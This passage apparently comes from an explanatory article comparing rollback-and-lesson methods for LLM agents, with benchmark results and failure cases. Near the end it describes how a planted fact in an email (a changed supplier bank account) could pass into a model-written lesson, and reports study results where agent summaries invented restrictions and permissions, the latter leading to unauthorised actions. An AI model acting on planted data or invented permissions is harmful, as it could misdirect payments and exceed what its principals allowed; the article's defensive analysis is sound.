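With the two stronger models, combining rollback with lessons gained clearly more than either alone. With Qwen3-14B, adding lessons to rollback gained 1.25 points, or about three of the 271 tasks, which could be chance. Forgetting was also incomplete in the "rollback without lessons" condition, because the reviewer could still use the memory even though the acting agent could not.

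When the scheduled reviews came at fixed intervals, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 76.75% to 69.00%, while Qwen3-14B did slightly better. On these tasks, RIR made about one rollback per run, compared with about three for GA-Rollback. RIR needed 10 to 13 extra model calls per task.

### What the optimality result proves

Yu and colleagues also prove that RIR is in one sense at least as good as more limited methods. Suppose a method j can return only to certain checkpoints, for example only to the start. At each checkpoint it can write the same memories as RIR, and both have the same budget. RIR could then copy every decision that j makes. If Π_RIR and Π_j are the sets of policies available to the two methods, Π_j is part of Π_RIR, and therefore

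V*(Π_RIR) ≥ V*(Π_j),

where V* is the best success rate that any policy in the set can achieve, or at least come arbitrarily close to.

The proof is correct, but it is weak evidence of how well RIR performs. It shows that the best possible policy gets no worse when more options are available, but RIR's decisions come from a language model that may not find that policy.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the result concerns capacity and does not guarantee performance, and their own ablations show the difference. When Qwen3.8-27B picked a checkpoint in a single step instead of first narrowing the range, it could still choose any saved checkpoint, but it completed only 71.96% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 75.64% when it kept the lessons and never rolled back. The capacity result also can't show that the four fields are a good way to organise the memory, because it assumes that both methods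 can write the same memories.

### What AgentRewind and GA-Rollback carry over

The three systems differ in who writes the lesson and what it may contain.

| System | Who writes the lesson | What carries over | Protection against bad lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIR | Separate calls to the agent's own model | The four memory fields | Rules about evidence, conditions and the current state |
| AgentRewind | The agent, when it decides to go back | Notes from all earlier attempts, such as disproved hypotheses and alternative strategies | According to Yu and colleagues, no explicit treatment of whether a note is still valid after the rollback |
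| GA-Rollback | An assistant model that checks each action | The assistant's feedback and a record of past mistakes | A filter that discards feedback with low confidence |

In AgentRewind, the agent also picks the checkpoint from a list that summarises each earlier step. Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, and on MettleBench, their own benchmark of 82 engineering tasks. Each MettleBench task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements, and after every submission the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed.

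| Strategy after a failure | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start over with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solves about four more tasks than simply continuing does. In another test, both strategies started from identical copies of 50 runs that had already failed. Continuing rescued 8% of them, and AgentRewind rescued 30%.

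One MettleBench task shows how a lesson from a failed attempt can help. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, including six that were broken on purpose and had to stay that way. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the originals exactly. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, with its repairs intact and a note about what the setting does. It then used the right setting and completed the task.

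GA-Rollback comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*. When the assistant finds a mistake, the software resets the environment, replays the actions before the mistake, and gives the agent the assistant's feedback. The software first calculates the assistant's average probability for the words of its feedback,

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m)/m,

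where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and m the number of tokens. It ignores the feedback if the score is below 0.93. With Qwen2.5-14B, removing this filter reduced success on ALFWorld from 88.1% to 82.8%. But the score measures how confident the model is, not whether it is right, so a confident false diagnosis passes.

Across arithmetic puzzles, ALFWorld and a simulated online shop, the same model averaged 39.2% without recovery, 48.8% with GA-Rollback, 50.1% with Reflexion and 53.8% with both. On the puzzles, success rose from 6.8% with a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant to 19.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Long tasks remained difficult, partly because the assistant had trouble deciding how far to roll back.

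The scores in the two papers aren't comparable with RIR's because the tasks and models differ. Yu and colleagues did test RIR directly against GA-Rollback combined with Reflexion, and RIR's average was 8.21 points higher with DeepSeek-V3 and 1.75 points higher with Qwen3.8-27B.

### When the lesson itself is false

All three systems share a weakness because the model that writes the lesson has read the abandoned branch. If the branch misled the model, the lesson can preserve the error even when the rollback otherwise worked.

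Yu and colleagues report a run in which an agent in ALFWorld had to put a clean cloth on the countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and since it could hold only one object at a time, every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed these failures to the objects, and the memory soon listed the cloth as something the agent could not pick up.

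The first three rollbacks returned to points where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth went back to the beginning, when its hand was empty and it could have taken the cloth. But the agent picked up the towel again, and the memory still listed the cloth as unusable. The run failed after 100 steps and nine rollbacks. RIR's instructions tell the model to suspect the agent's own state when an action has no effect, but the model did not apply them correctly.

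A lesson can also be harmless but useless. In a ScienceWorld run, a recipe called for mixing paper with red paint. The agent's first attempt to pick up the paper failed, and the memory recorded that the agent needed the correct name or method. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and never tried to mix anything. Yu and colleagues selected these two runs as examples and gave the agent extra steps, so the runs don't show how often such failures occur.

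A planted claim could be harder to stop than an honest mistake. RIR accepts a fact only if an action and its result support it, but reading an email is an action, and the email's text is the result. In the Marlow example, "Marlow's account ends in 9026" would therefore satisfy the rule. The ban on instructions might exclude "Please use the new account for all future invoices", but not the new account number stated as a fact. Models that summarise conversations seem to have a similar weakness. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often flag planted instructions in their summaries but rarely flag planted data.

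The papers on RIR, AgentRewind and GA-Rollback report no tests with planted text. Searches found no other experiment that plants a claim in a branch, rolls the branch back, and checks whether a model-written lesson carries the claim into the next attempt. Uyar's agent did save a planted instruction in a note, but there was no rollback before it wrote the note.

The closest measurements of mistakes made without an attacker come from compaction, where an agent summarises its own progress and continues from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on office and coding tasks. On new versions of the tasks, 1.2% of Qwen's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss's contained a restriction that did not exist. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss's. The true rates may be higher, because Chu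 checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

Some of these errors closely resemble stale claims after a rollback. In one run, a manager approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still listed it. Chu traced 42 summaries with false permissions on the new tasks, and 18 of them followed a withdrawn approval.

To test whether the false sentences affected the agent's actions, Chu restored the environment to the moment of the summary, replaced the sentences with neutral text and reran the next steps. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120 in two sets of runs, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu did not plan the first analysis in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The main planned test found no clear effect for false restrictions.

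Better instructions reduced some of the errors. The original instruction was only "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Such an explanation might help with accidental mistakes in a lesson, but Chu did not test it against planted text.

A safer option is to take the lesson from a source that the branch could not influence. When Zhuang and colleagues had the agent start over, an ordinary program wrote the record of earlier failures from the results of the automatic checks. GPT-5.4 did much better on MettleBench with that record than when it continued, although starting over did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Such a record still carries some risk because it includes log excerpts, which can contain text from the branch.

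In the Marlow example, the harness could give the next attempt the supervisor's reason for the abort (nobody had phoned the supplier) and the database's error message about the missing reason code. Neither has to pass through a model that has read the email. Any other insight from the cancelled run would be lost, but that is probably acceptable for a change of bank details.
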